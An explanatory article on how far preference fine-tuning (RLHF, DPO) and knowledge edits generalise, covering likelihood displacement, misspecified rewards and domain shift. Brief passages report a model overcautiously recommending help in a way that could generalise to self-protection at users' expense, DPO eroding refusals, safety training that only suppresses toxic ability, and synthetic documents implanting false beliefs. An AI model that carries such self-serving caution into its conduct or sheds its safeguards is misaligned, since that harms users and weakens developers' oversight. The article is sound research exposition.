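# How far preference fine-tuning and factual edits generalise beyond their training examples

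## What does it mean for fine-tuning or an edit to generalise?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and predicts how it will continue, one word or piece of a word at a time. Its predictions depend on its weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, developers run the model over an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web, and keep adjusting the weights to make the words that came next in the text more probable. Developers don't enter facts by hand, so if a pretrained model writes a cake recipe with an oven temperature of 350°F, it does so because many recipes in its training text gave that temperature.

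Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller and more deliberately chosen set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the examples are prompts with good answers, and the model learns to reproduce the answers. Preference fine-tuning uses preference pairs. Each pair is a prompt with two answers, one of which a person or another model has marked as better, and training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a separate reward model on the pairs to give higher scores to the kind of answer people preferred, and then train the language model to produce answers that score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model.

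A knowledge edit aims only to replace one fact and leave the rest of the model unchanged. Facts go out of date, and retraining a large model to fix a few of them costs too much. Locate-then-edit methods, such as ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, identify weights that seem to store the fact and change only those. In synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), a developer instead generates thousands of documents that read like ordinary web text and presuppose the new fact, then trains the model on them.

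In all of these methods, the developer supplies a limited set of examples, but the weights that change are also used for other things the model does, so the effect can extend beyond those examples. It generalises when it appears on inputs the developer never used. In most of machine learning, generalising usually means something good, but here the term is neutral because the developer wanted only some of the wider effects and the rest are damage.

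### The training distribution and what lies outside it

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained a model on the claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F (roughly 230°C instead of 175°C). The false figure is useful for research because a model that answers 450°F almost certainly learned it from the new training. To explain generalisation, this section treats the figure as if it were a correction. For preference training, it uses an invented example in which a developer collects pairs of answers about medicines, and the preferred answer in every pair is the more cautious one.

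The training distribution is the kind of input the examples come from, as defined by subject, wording, format and task. Suppose all the medicine pairs begin with a short English question about a common painkiller. Another such question may be new to the model, but it is within the distribution. A question about sleeping pills is out of distribution because it changes the subject, and a request for a patient leaflet is out of distribution because it changes the task. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) makes much the same distinction, reporting results for unseen samples separately from those for out-of-topic and out-of-task samples.

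Developers often fine-tune a model under a fixed system prompt, a block of text ahead of the user's message that sets a persona or general rules. This prompt also affects how far the trained behaviour generalises. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, fine-tuned 120 models, one for each combination of four behaviours, fifteen system prompts and two base models. They took the rate of the behaviour under the training prompt and subtracted its average rate under the other prompts, leaving out any that asked for the behaviour outright. A large difference means that the behaviour was mostly confined to the training prompt. The difference varied widely. Behaviour learned under "You are a helpful assistant" tended to appear under other prompts too, while behaviour learned under some of the more specific prompts rarely did.

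Generalisation matters to developers because they can test only a small part of what people will ask a deployed model and must infer how it will handle the rest. *Teaching Claude why*, by the model developer Anthropic, gives this as a reason against training directly on the scenario that an evaluation uses. An improved evaluation result is better evidence about situations that no evaluation captures if it comes from training on quite different material.

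A fine-tuned model can do well on one dataset it wasn't trained on and no better than guessing on another. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two openly available model families, OPT and OLMo 2, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained each model on at most 128 examples from one dataset, then tested it on seven other datasets for the same task. The largest OPT model scored 96.1% on the dataset it was trained on and 86.0% on a second one. It scored 58.8% on HANS, which was designed to expose reliance on surface cues, and 49.7% on PAWS, where guessing gives 50%.

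Boglioni and colleagues then checked whether a model that scores higher on one outside test than its score on the training dataset predicts also does so on another. Some pairs of tests were positively correlated in this way and others negatively, and a pair that was positively correlated for one model was not always so for another. OPT dates from 2022 and OLMo 2 from 2024, and this is a single task, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems. Even so, a good score on one out-of-distribution test seems to be weak evidence of a good score on another.

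### Six distances at which to test a change

The table orders possible tests by how far they are from the training examples. The smart-oven task comes from Slocum and colleagues, and the other questions are illustrations.

| Distance | After the cake correction | After the medicine training | Wanted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question | "At what temperature do I bake a cake?" | A prompt from the training pairs | The trained answer |
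| Paraphrase | "How hot should my oven be for a cake?" | The same prompt in other words | The trained answer |
| Logical consequence | "My oven stops at 400°F. Is that enough for a cake?" | "Can I add a cold remedy with the same painkiller in it?" | An answer that follows from the lesson |
| Conceptual query | "What does heat do to batter, and why this temperature?" | "Why can two safe medicines be unsafe together?" | An explanation consistent with the lesson |
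| Practical task | Write the control program for a smart oven | Plan a week of medicines for an elderly relative | Work that applies the lesson unprompted |
| Unrelated question | "Who painted *Guernica*?" | "Suggest a name for my cat." | No change |

The first two rows are short, benchmark-style queries with fixed answers and wording close to the training examples. A model can pass them by reproducing what it saw in training. The middle rows are much harder to pass that way, because the question doesn't contain the trained answer and repeating that answer would not be enough.

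Slocum and colleagues used three tests for these outer distances. The first set practical tasks, such as writing the oven program or a web page with a recipe. The second asked about direct consequences of the fact without mentioning it, for instance about heat safety rules in commercial bakeries. The third asked for rough estimates several steps removed from the fact, such as a bakery's budget for equipment maintenance, which depends on how long ovens last and therefore on how hot they run. A second language model judged whether each answer fitted the new fact or the old one, and the researchers calculated their rates only from answers that clearly fitted one of them.

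Change is therefore desirable in the first five rows and harmful in the last. The difficult questions are those that are close in subject to the correction but logically independent of it. A correction about cakes should not change the temperature given for roast chicken, even though chicken, ovens and degrees all appear near cakes in the training text.

A fact also doesn't always determine what follows from it. Slocum and colleagues give the example of a model trained on the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance. The model could conclude that the Earth's year has a different length, or that something else keeps the year as it is, and the new law alone doesn't determine which is right. To address this, they wrote a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the implanted fact is true, including its background and some of its consequences, and worked from that.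 Many edits consist of a single sentence that doesn't specify what should follow.

The right scope is harder to determine for preference training, because logic often does not settle it. The invented medicine pairs fit the lessons "take care with drug doses" and "add a warning to every answer" equally well. The developer knows which lesson was intended, but only tests on other subjects will show which one the model learned.

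### Efficacy, paraphrase generalisation and locality

Research on knowledge editing has standard scores for parts of this scale. Efficacy is how often the edited model gives the new answer to the question used for the edit. *EAMET* (2025) computes it as the share of edited facts for which the new answer is the model's most probable one. Other papers call efficacy reliability or edit success.

Paraphrase generalisation is how often the model still gives the new answer when the prompt is reworded. Editing papers usually call this "generalisation", which can mislead readers because a high score covers the second row of the table but none of the rows below it. Many papers use "portability" for those lower rows. In *CaseEdit* (2025), it means correct use of the edited fact in multi-step reasoning or in later tasks. *EAMET* also counts questions that only replace the subject's name with an alias,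 so two portability scores may come from tests of quite different difficulty.

Locality is how far unrelated facts and abilities stay unchanged after an edit. An edit that does nothing would score perfectly, so *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) treats a locality result as invalid when few of the edits succeeded. The choice of control questions matters just as much. In the sample items in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026), an edit about the country where jazz began is paired with a control question about the kind of music Hamid Drake plays, which could detect unintended changes to neighbouring facts. An edit about OpenCV, a software library, is paired with a question about the Spanish Inquisition, which would detect side effects only if they were very broad.

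### Too narrow and too wide

Fine-tuning or an edit that generalises too little changes the trained answer and little else. GRACE, an editing method that keeps its edits in a separate store, is close to a pure example, because it retrieves an edit only when a new input produces nearly the same internal activity as the original question did. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested it on models that handle both images and text, and found near-perfect locality and minimal generality. Edits made with the other methods in the study generalised further, but on questions that required using the edited fact, editing usually didn't change whether the model answered correctly.

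Slocum and colleagues found the same failure with text alone. They used AlphaEdit, which needs each fact as a subject with an old and a new object, such as "the optimal temperature for cake baking is 350F → 450F", and split the longer descriptions into many such edits. The model often adopted one aspect of a fact but did not reliably use the new information in practical tasks or questions about consequences.

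Fine-tuning can also fail in the opposite way, by changing a model's behaviour where the change wasn't intended. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how, in training a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT, the company unknowingly gave high rewards to metaphors with creatures in them. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. The reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, yet when OpenAI tracked the habit through training, mentions without the prompt rose by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it. Some of the later spread may have come from training directly on goblin mentions rather than from generalisation, because developers reuse model outputs as training data, and OpenAI found many goblins in the fine-tuning data for a later model, GPT-5.5.

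Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes a risk that is more serious than the goblins and very close to the medicine example. A model that learns to always recommend professional help on emotional topics, even when that does not serve the person, might become more generally inclined to protect itself at the user's expense. Anthropic presents this as its current understanding and gives no measurement for it.

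Implanted facts can also spread too far. Slocum and colleagues used SDF to implant a false approval history for Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. In one of their examples, the model brings up Relyvrio when asked about choosing a career in healthcare policy. Such irrelevant mentions became much rarer when they mixed ordinary web text into the training data and put a special marker at the start of each synthetic document. Across the facts they tested, the models still mentioned the implanted subject somewhat more often than the original model did.

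A single edit can both fail to change related facts and corrupt nearby ones, although the study of vision-language models reports a consistent trade-off between generality and locality. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, ran five editing methods on GPT-J, a small model from 2021. For each edit, they listed the related facts that ought to change and the nearby facts that ought to stay the same. On average, about 63% of the facts that ought to change did so correctly, and about 65% of those that ought to stay the same went from right to wrong.

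Such figures depend heavily on the set-up. MEMIT reached 58% on the related facts in that experiment, but *Knowledge Updating?* (2025), a comparison of ten editing methods, found that MEMIT did not generalise at all. Methods that generalised about equally well also differed in how many other facts they corrupted. AlphaEdit and GLAME, which uses a knowledge graph to find related facts, carried the edit to 67% and 68% of the facts that should have changed, but AlphaEdit corrupted 71% of the facts that should have stayed the same, and GLAME 54%.

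## What does training on preference pairs change inside a model?

Preference training acts on the relative probability of the two answers in a pair, so the preferred (chosen) answer can become less probable in absolute terms if the dispreferred (rejected) one loses even more. The reason is easiest to see in DPO, because *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) reduced the two stages of RLHF to a single formula.

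### From a preference to a formula

RLHF needs a link between rewards and choices, and it usually takes this from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. The model gives every answer a number, its reward r, and assumes that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

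With equal rewards the chance is 50%. A lead of one unit makes it 73%, and a lead of three units 95%.

Developers fit the reward model by looking for the rewards that make the recorded preferences most probable, and then train the language model to maximise

average reward − β × KL(π, π₀)

Here π(y) and π₀(y) are the probabilities that the model and a reference model give to an answer y. The reference model is a frozen copy from before preference training, usually the SFT model. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the model's own answers. It is zero when the two models give the same probabilities and grows as they diverge, and β sets how strongly divergence is penalised. The penalty is used because the reward model is accurate only for answers like those it was trained on, and because without the penalty the language model may produce only a few high-scoring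 answers.

This objective has an exact solution. Written out, it is the sum over all answers of π(y) × (r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y))). Moving the reward inside the logarithm turns the sum into a constant minus β times the KL divergence between π and the following distribution:

π*(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so π* is the best possible model. Z is the sum of π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) over every possible answer to the prompt, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. The solution multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward. One extra unit of reward makes an answer about 22,000 times more probable relative to the others when β is 0.1, and 2.7 times more probable when β is 1.

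Nobody can compute Z, because there are far too many possible answers. Rafailov and colleagues got round this by rearranging the solution to give the reward in terms of the model:

r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z

Z depends on the prompt and is the same for both answers. It therefore cancels in the difference r(A) − r(B), which is all that the Bradley-Terry model needs. Putting that difference into the reward model's training objective gives the DPO loss for a pair, with y⁺ for the chosen answer and y⁻ for the rejected one:

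loss = −log σ(β log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − β log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)))

The quantity β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) is the answer's implicit reward, and the difference between the two implicit rewards is the margin. Minimising the loss means widening the margin. Each training step changes the weights in proportion to

β × σ(−margin) × (∇log π(y⁺) − ∇log π(y⁻))

The symbol ∇ is the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights raises a quantity fastest. The bracket therefore combines a push to make the chosen answer more likely with an equally weighted push to make the rejected one less likely. The factor σ(−margin) is 0.5 for every pair at the start of training. It approaches 1 for pairs the model ranks in the wrong order by a wide margin, and 0 for pairs it ranks in the right order by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that training without this factor could make the model's output degenerate.

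### A falling loss and a less likely answer

Suppose β is 0.1 and the natural log probabilities of the answers in one pair change as follows. They are large negative numbers because any particular long answer is improbable.

| | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability in the reference model | −10 | −12 |
| Log-probability after training | −11 | −20 |
| Change | −1 | −8 |
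| Implicit reward (β × change) | −0.1 | −0.8 |

Before training, the model and the reference are identical, so the margin is zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.693. After training, the margin is −0.1 − (−0.8) = 0.7, and the loss is −log σ(0.7), or about 0.403. The loss has fallen, but the model is now only 37% as likely as before to produce the chosen answer, since e^(−1) is about 0.37. The loss would also be about 0.403 if the chosen answer's log-probability had risen from −10 to −3 and the rejected answer's had stayed at −12.

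During preference training, the average log-probability of the chosen answers can fall even as the loss falls. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) called this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. Several earlier studies had noticed it without agreeing on the cause.

Half of each update pushes the chosen answer's probability up and the other half pushes the rejected answer's down, but both act on the same weights, so they can interfere. Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, showed that one small step changes the chosen answer's probability in proportion to the squared length of its gradient minus the inner product of the two answers' gradients. The inner product is large when both answers depend on the same weights in the same way. If it exceeds the squared length, the chosen answer's probability falls.

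A toy model with two weights shows how DPO can make both answers less likely. Suppose that raising the first weight by one unit adds 1 to the chosen answer's log-probability and 2 to the rejected answer's, while raising the second adds 1 to the rejected answer's alone. The chosen gradient is then (1, 0) and the rejected gradient is (2, 1). DPO moves the weights along the difference, (−1, −1). A full step in that direction lowers the chosen log-probability by 1 and the rejected one by 3, so both fall while the margin between them grows. When Jian and colleagues tracked a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, through training, the log-probability of the chosen answers rose slowly and then fell, and the term in their formula correspondingly changed from positive to negative.

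### Where the lost probability goes

Probabilities add up to one, so any probability that the chosen and rejected answers together lose goes to other answers. Razin and colleagues call this benign if those answers are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. They tested this in a very simple setting, where each test used a single prompt and the answers were one token long (a word or piece of a word). Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to reply whether it agreed.

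In every run, the probability of the preferred token fell by between 0.21 and 0.96 at some point in training. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" reduced the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" reduced the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but the gains went to harmless variants such as lowercase "yes".

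In their explanation, a model holds a vector for each token it can output, and a token becomes more probable when the model's internal state points in the direction of its vector. Training on a pair moves the state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. If "No" and "Never" have similar vectors, the subtraction removes most of what they share, including much of what makes "No" a negative answer. What remains may point towards unrelated tokens or towards "Yes".

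For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the model's internal states as it processes the two answers. They sorted pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, by this score and trained on subsets of 512 pairs. The higher the score, the more the probability of the chosen answers fell, while training on the lowest-scoring pairs raised it. An earlier proposed measure, the number of characters that differ between the answers, predicted almost none of this change. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected answer was often longer.

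In the most practically important experiment, Razin and colleagues took two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests and had each produce two answers to every request. They marked refusals as preferred and trained with DPO. For more than 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals, so the two answers were similar, as "No" and "Never" are. The refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with similar drops on held-out requests. When they trained on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity scores, the refusal rate rose.

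These are small models from 2024, and Razin and colleagues note that DPO has often improved general instruction-following, so displacement may frequently be harmless. Research on the problem continues, though. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) describes how DPO tends to reduce the probabilities of both answers to zero, and looks for training objectives that avoid this. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) reviews the proposed causes and finds that several studies attribute displacement to pairs of similar answers, although they measure similarity differently. It also cites repeated findings that DPO worsens mathematics and reasoning, where only a few answers are correct and displaced probability is therefore more likely to go to a wrong one.

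In a small example, Jian and colleagues sampled 500 responses from the Qwen model to the question "11 × 12 = ?". They used five correct responses as chosen and five incorrect ones as rejected, and left out the response that was already most probable. DPO raised the probability of the chosen responses and lowered that of the rejected ones, as intended. It also raised the probability of the initially most probable response, although no pair contained it.

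*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces displacement to the normalisation term, Z, which DPO leaves out. Z is the only part of the derivation that includes all the other possible answers, so once it cancels, the loss contains only the two answers in the pair. The remaining answers can gain or lose probability without directly affecting the loss. A developer who watches only the margin would miss this, because *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) notes that a better margin doesn't imply healthier answer probabilities.

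A competing explanation is an imbalance between the two answers. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*, observe that the loss is equally sensitive to the two log-probabilities but not to the probabilities themselves. In the worked example the rejected answer ends up about 8,100 times less probable than the chosen one, so the loss is 8,100 times as sensitive to a small absolute change in its probability. They argue that this leads DPO to overestimate answers that the training data doesn't cover. But their analysis assumes that raising one answer's score barely affects any other's, and under that assumption training on a single pair would always raise the chosen answer's probability. Razin and colleagues saw that probability fall in every run that trained on a single pair, so the imbalance, though real, can't be the whole explanation.

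### Which difference between the answers the model learns

A preference label records which answer the rater preferred, but not why. Suppose that in the invented medicine pairs, every cautious answer contains a warning and runs to more than 100 words, while every other answer is shorter and has no warning. One reward function could give a point for a warning, and another could give a point for exceeding 100 words. Both would score the chosen answer one point higher on every training pair, so both would predict the rater's choice with 73% probability. Their loss would be the same, and further training on these pairs would not distinguish them. But on a new pair, with a short answer that contains a warning and a long one that doesn't, the first function would favour the short answer at 73% and the second would favour the long one at 73%.

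Rafailov and colleagues discuss a different, harmless kind of ambiguity. Adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes neither the preferences between those answers nor the best model. Rewarding warnings, however, leads to a different model than rewarding length.

The update does not separate the intended quality from the answer's other features. An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the push towards the chosen answer applies to its greeting, headings and tone as well as its advice. If these features vary at random between chosen and rejected answers, the pushes tend to cancel out over many pairs. But training reinforces any feature that regularly accompanies the chosen answer, along with the intended quality. Pairs meant to teach factual accuracy can therefore also teach a polished style if the accurate answers are more polished.

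*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) tries to correct for this within DPO. It treats the observed reward as the intended reward plus a contribution from an unwanted concept. To estimate that contribution, it shifts the model's internal state along a direction that represents the concept, then measures how much more probable each answer becomes. The difference between the two increases goes into the loss alongside the margin. If the concept already accounts for the preference, the loss starts low and the pair changes the weights less. The method needs a direction for the concept, so it is better suited to biases the developer already suspects than to ones nobody has noticed.

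### Whether training removes an ability or routes around it

A model that stops producing some kind of text after DPO may have lost the ability to produce it or may just have stopped using that ability. Lee, Bai and colleagues investigated this for toxic language in GPT2-medium, a small model from 2019, in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024).

The model has 24 layers, and each adds something to a running internal state of 1,024 numbers. Part of each layer consists of 4,096 pairs of vectors, each pair made up of a key and a value. When the state points in the direction of a key, the layer adds the matching value vector to the state. Some value vectors make particular kinds of word more probable. Lee and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic comments from the model's internal state, with 94% accuracy, and then looked for value vectors that pointed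 the same way as the classifier. Several of these promoted insults and obscenities. Subtracting one of them from the final state lowered the average toxicity score of the model's output from 0.453 to 0.305, so these vectors did contribute to the toxic output.

They then built 24,576 preference pairs from Wikipedia sentences, each with an ordinary continuation as the chosen answer and a toxic one as the rejected answer. Training converged after about 6,000 pairs. The toxicity score fell by roughly half, to 0.208, on 1,199 prompts known to draw out extremely toxic text, and the model became only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. Training on encyclopedia sentences therefore reduced toxicity on much more provocative prompts, but didn't eliminate it.

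The model's weights seemed almost unchanged. Every set of weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original (1 means exactly the same direction), and the toxic value vectors were still in place but were activated less. Many tiny changes in earlier layers together shifted the internal state away from the toxic keys. Oddly, most of the changed value vectors had moved in the opposite direction to this shift. Lee and colleagues explain that the neurons controlling these vectors are mostly inactive on these prompts, and in this model an inactive neuron has a slightly negative activation, which reverses the sign of what it adds.

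The drop in activation is better evidence that the ability survived than the similarity of the weights, because light training of any kind leaves most weights nearly unchanged. Lee and colleagues also restored the original level of toxicity by altering a few weights directly. They suspect that the penalty for moving away from the reference model encourages small, scattered changes, but they didn't test that. They studied only one old model and one behaviour. They also used the same classifier to generate the toxic answers and to find the toxic vectors, so they may have missed toxicity that the classifier doesn't detect.

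If other behaviours work the same way, a trained preference will hold on an unfamiliar prompt only when the learned shift is large enough to keep the model's internal state away from states that produce the old behaviour. Training on the pairs can't guarantee this for prompts unlike those in the pairs.

### What the pairs contribute on unseen prompts

Each DPO update has one part that raises the probability of the chosen answer and another that lowers the probability of the rejected one. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how each part contributes to a model's final answers to prompts outside its training set. They first collected the fully trained model's answers to such prompts. Then they took copies of the model saved earlier in training and used the gradients to calculate whether each part of the next update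 would make those answers more or less probable.

Pythia-2.8B and Qwen3-1.7B were trained on UltraFeedback. On held-out UltraFeedback prompts, the half of the training signal that raises the probability of chosen answers accounted for nearly all of the movement towards each model's final answers. On prompts from HH-RLHF, a separate dataset of requests for help, raising chosen answers moved Pythia towards its final answers early in training, while lowering rejected answers moved it away. Later in training, these effects reversed. In Qwen, too, lowering rejected answers contributed steadily only in the later phase.

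Wang and colleagues removed whichever half was moving the model away from its endpoint, to test whether that half was still useful. Dropping the negative half early in training, or the positive half late, made a judge prefer the model's answers less often. They conclude that each half restrains the other for part of the training. A variant of DPO that gradually shifts weight from the chosen to the rejected answers outperformed standard DPO on AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction-following. The same analysis of two reinforcement learning methods found no such exchange of roles. In those methods, lowering the probability of poorly scored answers consistently worked against the positive half, which may help the model keep exploring alternatives.

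For DPO, this suggests that rejected answers matter more for prompts unlike those in the dataset than for prompts similar to them. A developer who chooses rejected answers carelessly may see little harm on similar prompts but more on others. The evidence is limited to fairly small models and a second dataset that is also about helpfulness. The endpoints are the final model's own responses, regardless of quality.

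Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, found that DPO can produce the wrong result even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. The derivation of DPO assumes that the model can represent any set of probabilities over answers. A real model has far fewer weights than there are possible prompts and answers, so it can't change every probability independently, and for many reward functions no setting of the weights produces matching implicit rewards. Statisticians call an estimator misspecified when the truth lies outside what it can represent. Gopalan and colleagues prove that DPO then settles on the closest reward function that the model can represent, where "closest" depends on how often the training data compares each pair of answers.

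Their example has three answers, A, B and C, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, so B is the best. The model has one adjustable weight, θ, and gives the answers probabilities in proportion to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. At θ = 0, each has a probability of one third. Any change to θ that makes A more likely makes B less likely. If nearly all the pairs compare A with C, DPO raises θ because people usually prefer A. With β at 10, θ settles close to 0.1, and B's probability falls from 33.3% to about 30.1%. The average reward falls from 2 to about 1.97, even though every preference in the data came from the true rewards and the optimisation worked correctly.

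If most of the pairs compare A with B instead, DPO lowers θ, correctly making the best answer more likely. The raters' preferences are the same in both cases, so the difference comes only from which answers were compared. Two-stage RLHF with an accurate reward model would also move θ in the right direction, because the reward model can represent the three rewards separately. The general analysis applies when β is large and the model stays close to its starting point, so it doesn't establish how often DPO moves θ the wrong way at β values such as the 0.1 in the worked example.

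More data of the same kind may therefore not help on unseen prompts. When a model can't represent all the rewards together, the most frequent comparisons determine the compromise it reaches, and the probabilities of rarely compared answers follow from that compromise. Gopalan and colleagues propose a remedy, AuxDPO, which gives each training answer an extra adjustable number to account for the part of the reward that the weights can't express. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam-style questions, where the original model scored 25.4%. Standard DPO raised the score to 27.1% and AuxDPO raised it to 39.3%. Both methods used the same dataset, so standard DPO evidently left unused some information in the pairs that was useful for these questions. Training with standard DPO on MMLU-Pro's own questions gave 46.6%.

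## Does preference fine-tuning carry over to new domains?

Preference fine-tuning usually improves a model's answers outside the training domain, though often by less than within it. In the largest recent comparison, examples from the new domain helped more than changing the training objective did, but they also made the model's answers much more alike.

In most experiments on this question, researchers train a model on preference pairs from a source domain, then test it in both that domain and a target domain. A judge, usually another language model, compares each of the model's answers with a reference answer. The win rate is the percentage of comparisons in which the judge prefers the model's answer, and the generalisation gap is the source-domain win rate minus the target-domain win rate.

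### An early comparison of SFT and RLHF

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) studied what each stage of RLHF contributes, using LLaMA 7B, a small model from early 2023. They compared SFT, RLHF and best-of-16 sampling, in which the SFT model writes sixteen answers and a reward model picks one. Best-of-16 uses a reward model, as RLHF does, but doesn't change the SFT model's weights, so the comparison helps to separate the effect of the reward model from that of reinforcement learning.

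For one task, the researchers trained the models to summarise Reddit posts, then tested them on news articles. Best-of-16 performed best in both domains and SFT worst, but the performance of all three methods fell by about the same amount on news. The reward model generalised well. It matched human raters' choices on 75.8% of Reddit comparisons and 71.6% of news comparisons, and the raters also agreed less with one another about news. Kirk and colleagues therefore attribute best-of-16's drop to the SFT model that wrote the candidate summaries.

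The other task was instruction following. On AlpacaEval, which differs only moderately from the training instructions, the gaps were again similar, although RLHF's win rate against SFT rose by about 3.5 points. On instructions with several steps that build on one another, RLHF generalised much better than SFT. The evidence for the paper's main claim, that RLHF generalises better, comes largely from this one difficult test set.

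RLHF also made the model's output less varied. Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts and measured how much they differed in wording and meaning. The RLHF model's summaries of the same post were much more alike than the SFT model's. Its summaries of different posts were also slightly more alike, which the researchers took as evidence of mode collapse, a tendency to use one style whatever the input.

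A stronger KL penalty reduced diversity further and also lowered quality, even though it keeps the model closer to the SFT model. On the instruction task, diversity did not differ meaningfully, possibly because the measures suit short texts. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* reports that SFT and reward-based training affect diversity differently, depending on whether one measures the model's predictions for each token or its complete outputs.

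### Can DPO's implicit reward judge unfamiliar answers?

The reward model that performed well on news articles was a separate model. DPO doesn't train one, but its implicit reward can also rank answers. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) tested whether this implicit reward ranks answers in new domains as accurately as an explicit reward model does.

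Lin and colleagues compared explicit reward models with the implicit reward learned through DPO. They trained each on one of three preference datasets, using Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B, and measured how often it scored the preferred answer higher. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the two were about equal, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of experiments. On five other datasets, the explicit model was ahead in over 90% of experiments. Across all the settings where the test data differed from the training data, they reported that the implicit reward's accuracy dropped by 3% on average and 7% at most.

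Those datasets differ in both prompts and answers, so Lin and colleagues also tested the two shifts separately on Gemma-2B. For prompt shift, they trained on Reddit summaries and tested on news summaries that the same raters had labelled. For response shift, they kept the prompts from UltraFeedback but had Llama-3-8B models write new answers, which GPT-4 ranked. The implicit reward did worse than the explicit one under both shifts.

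A few points of accuracy in a reward model can matter when a developer uses it to label new training data. In iterative DPO, the model writes new answers, a reward model picks the better and worse ones, and the model trains on those pairs. Gemma-2B started with a 5.9% win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, and ordinary DPO raised it to 10.1%. Two further rounds of iterative DPO raised it to 13.9% with the explicit reward model and 11.1% with the implicit one.

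Lin and colleagues suggest that the implicit reward depends on how well the model can generate text. DPO has to express its reward through the probabilities of whole answers, while an explicit reward model only has to produce a score. This is closely related to the misspecification that Gopalan and colleagues analysed. These accuracies measure how well a model ranks other models' answers, not how well it writes its own, so they are only indirect evidence of how a DPO-trained model will answer in a new domain.

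### Six methods and three changes of domain

The broadest direct test so far is by Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*. They started from the pretrained versions of Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, before any fine-tuning, and compared SFT and DPO with four other methods:

- **KTO** needs only single answers labelled good or bad.
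- **ORPO** combines SFT and a preference term in one stage, without a reference model.
- **PPO** is the reinforcement learning algorithm in standard RLHF.
- **GRPO** is a related algorithm that scores each answer relative to others the model wrote for the same prompt.

DPO, KTO and ORPO are offline methods, which train the model on a fixed set of answers. PPO and GRPO are online methods, in which the model keeps generating new answers during training and a reward model scores them.

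The three shifts were from Reddit summaries to news summaries, from an engineering forum to a cooking forum, and from prompts about cybercrime to prompts about violence and physical harm. GPT-5-nano judged the summaries and forum answers. The safety score was the percentage of responses that OpenAI's moderation system did not flag.

| Shift and model | Training | Source | Target | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
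| Summaries, Llama | None | 45.0 | 16.0 | 29.0 |
| | SFT on Reddit | 59.6 | 36.1 | 23.5 |
| | SFT and DPO on Reddit | 89.9 | 58.1 | 31.8 |
| | SFT and PPO on Reddit | 44.3 | 59.7 | −15.4 |
| | SFT and GRPO on Reddit | 62.6 | 58.8 | 3.8 |
| Forum answers, Llama | None | 54.6 | 61.4 | −6.8 |
| | SFT on both forums, DPO on engineering | 59.4 | 58.8 | 0.6 |
| Safety, Llama | None | 38.4 | 32.9 | 5.5 |
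| | GRPO with a reward model for cybercrime | 43.9 | 39.5 | 4.4 |
| Safety, OLMo | None | 35.9 | 48.2 | −12.3 |
| | KTO on cybercrime, without SFT | 74.5 | 76.5 | −2.0 |

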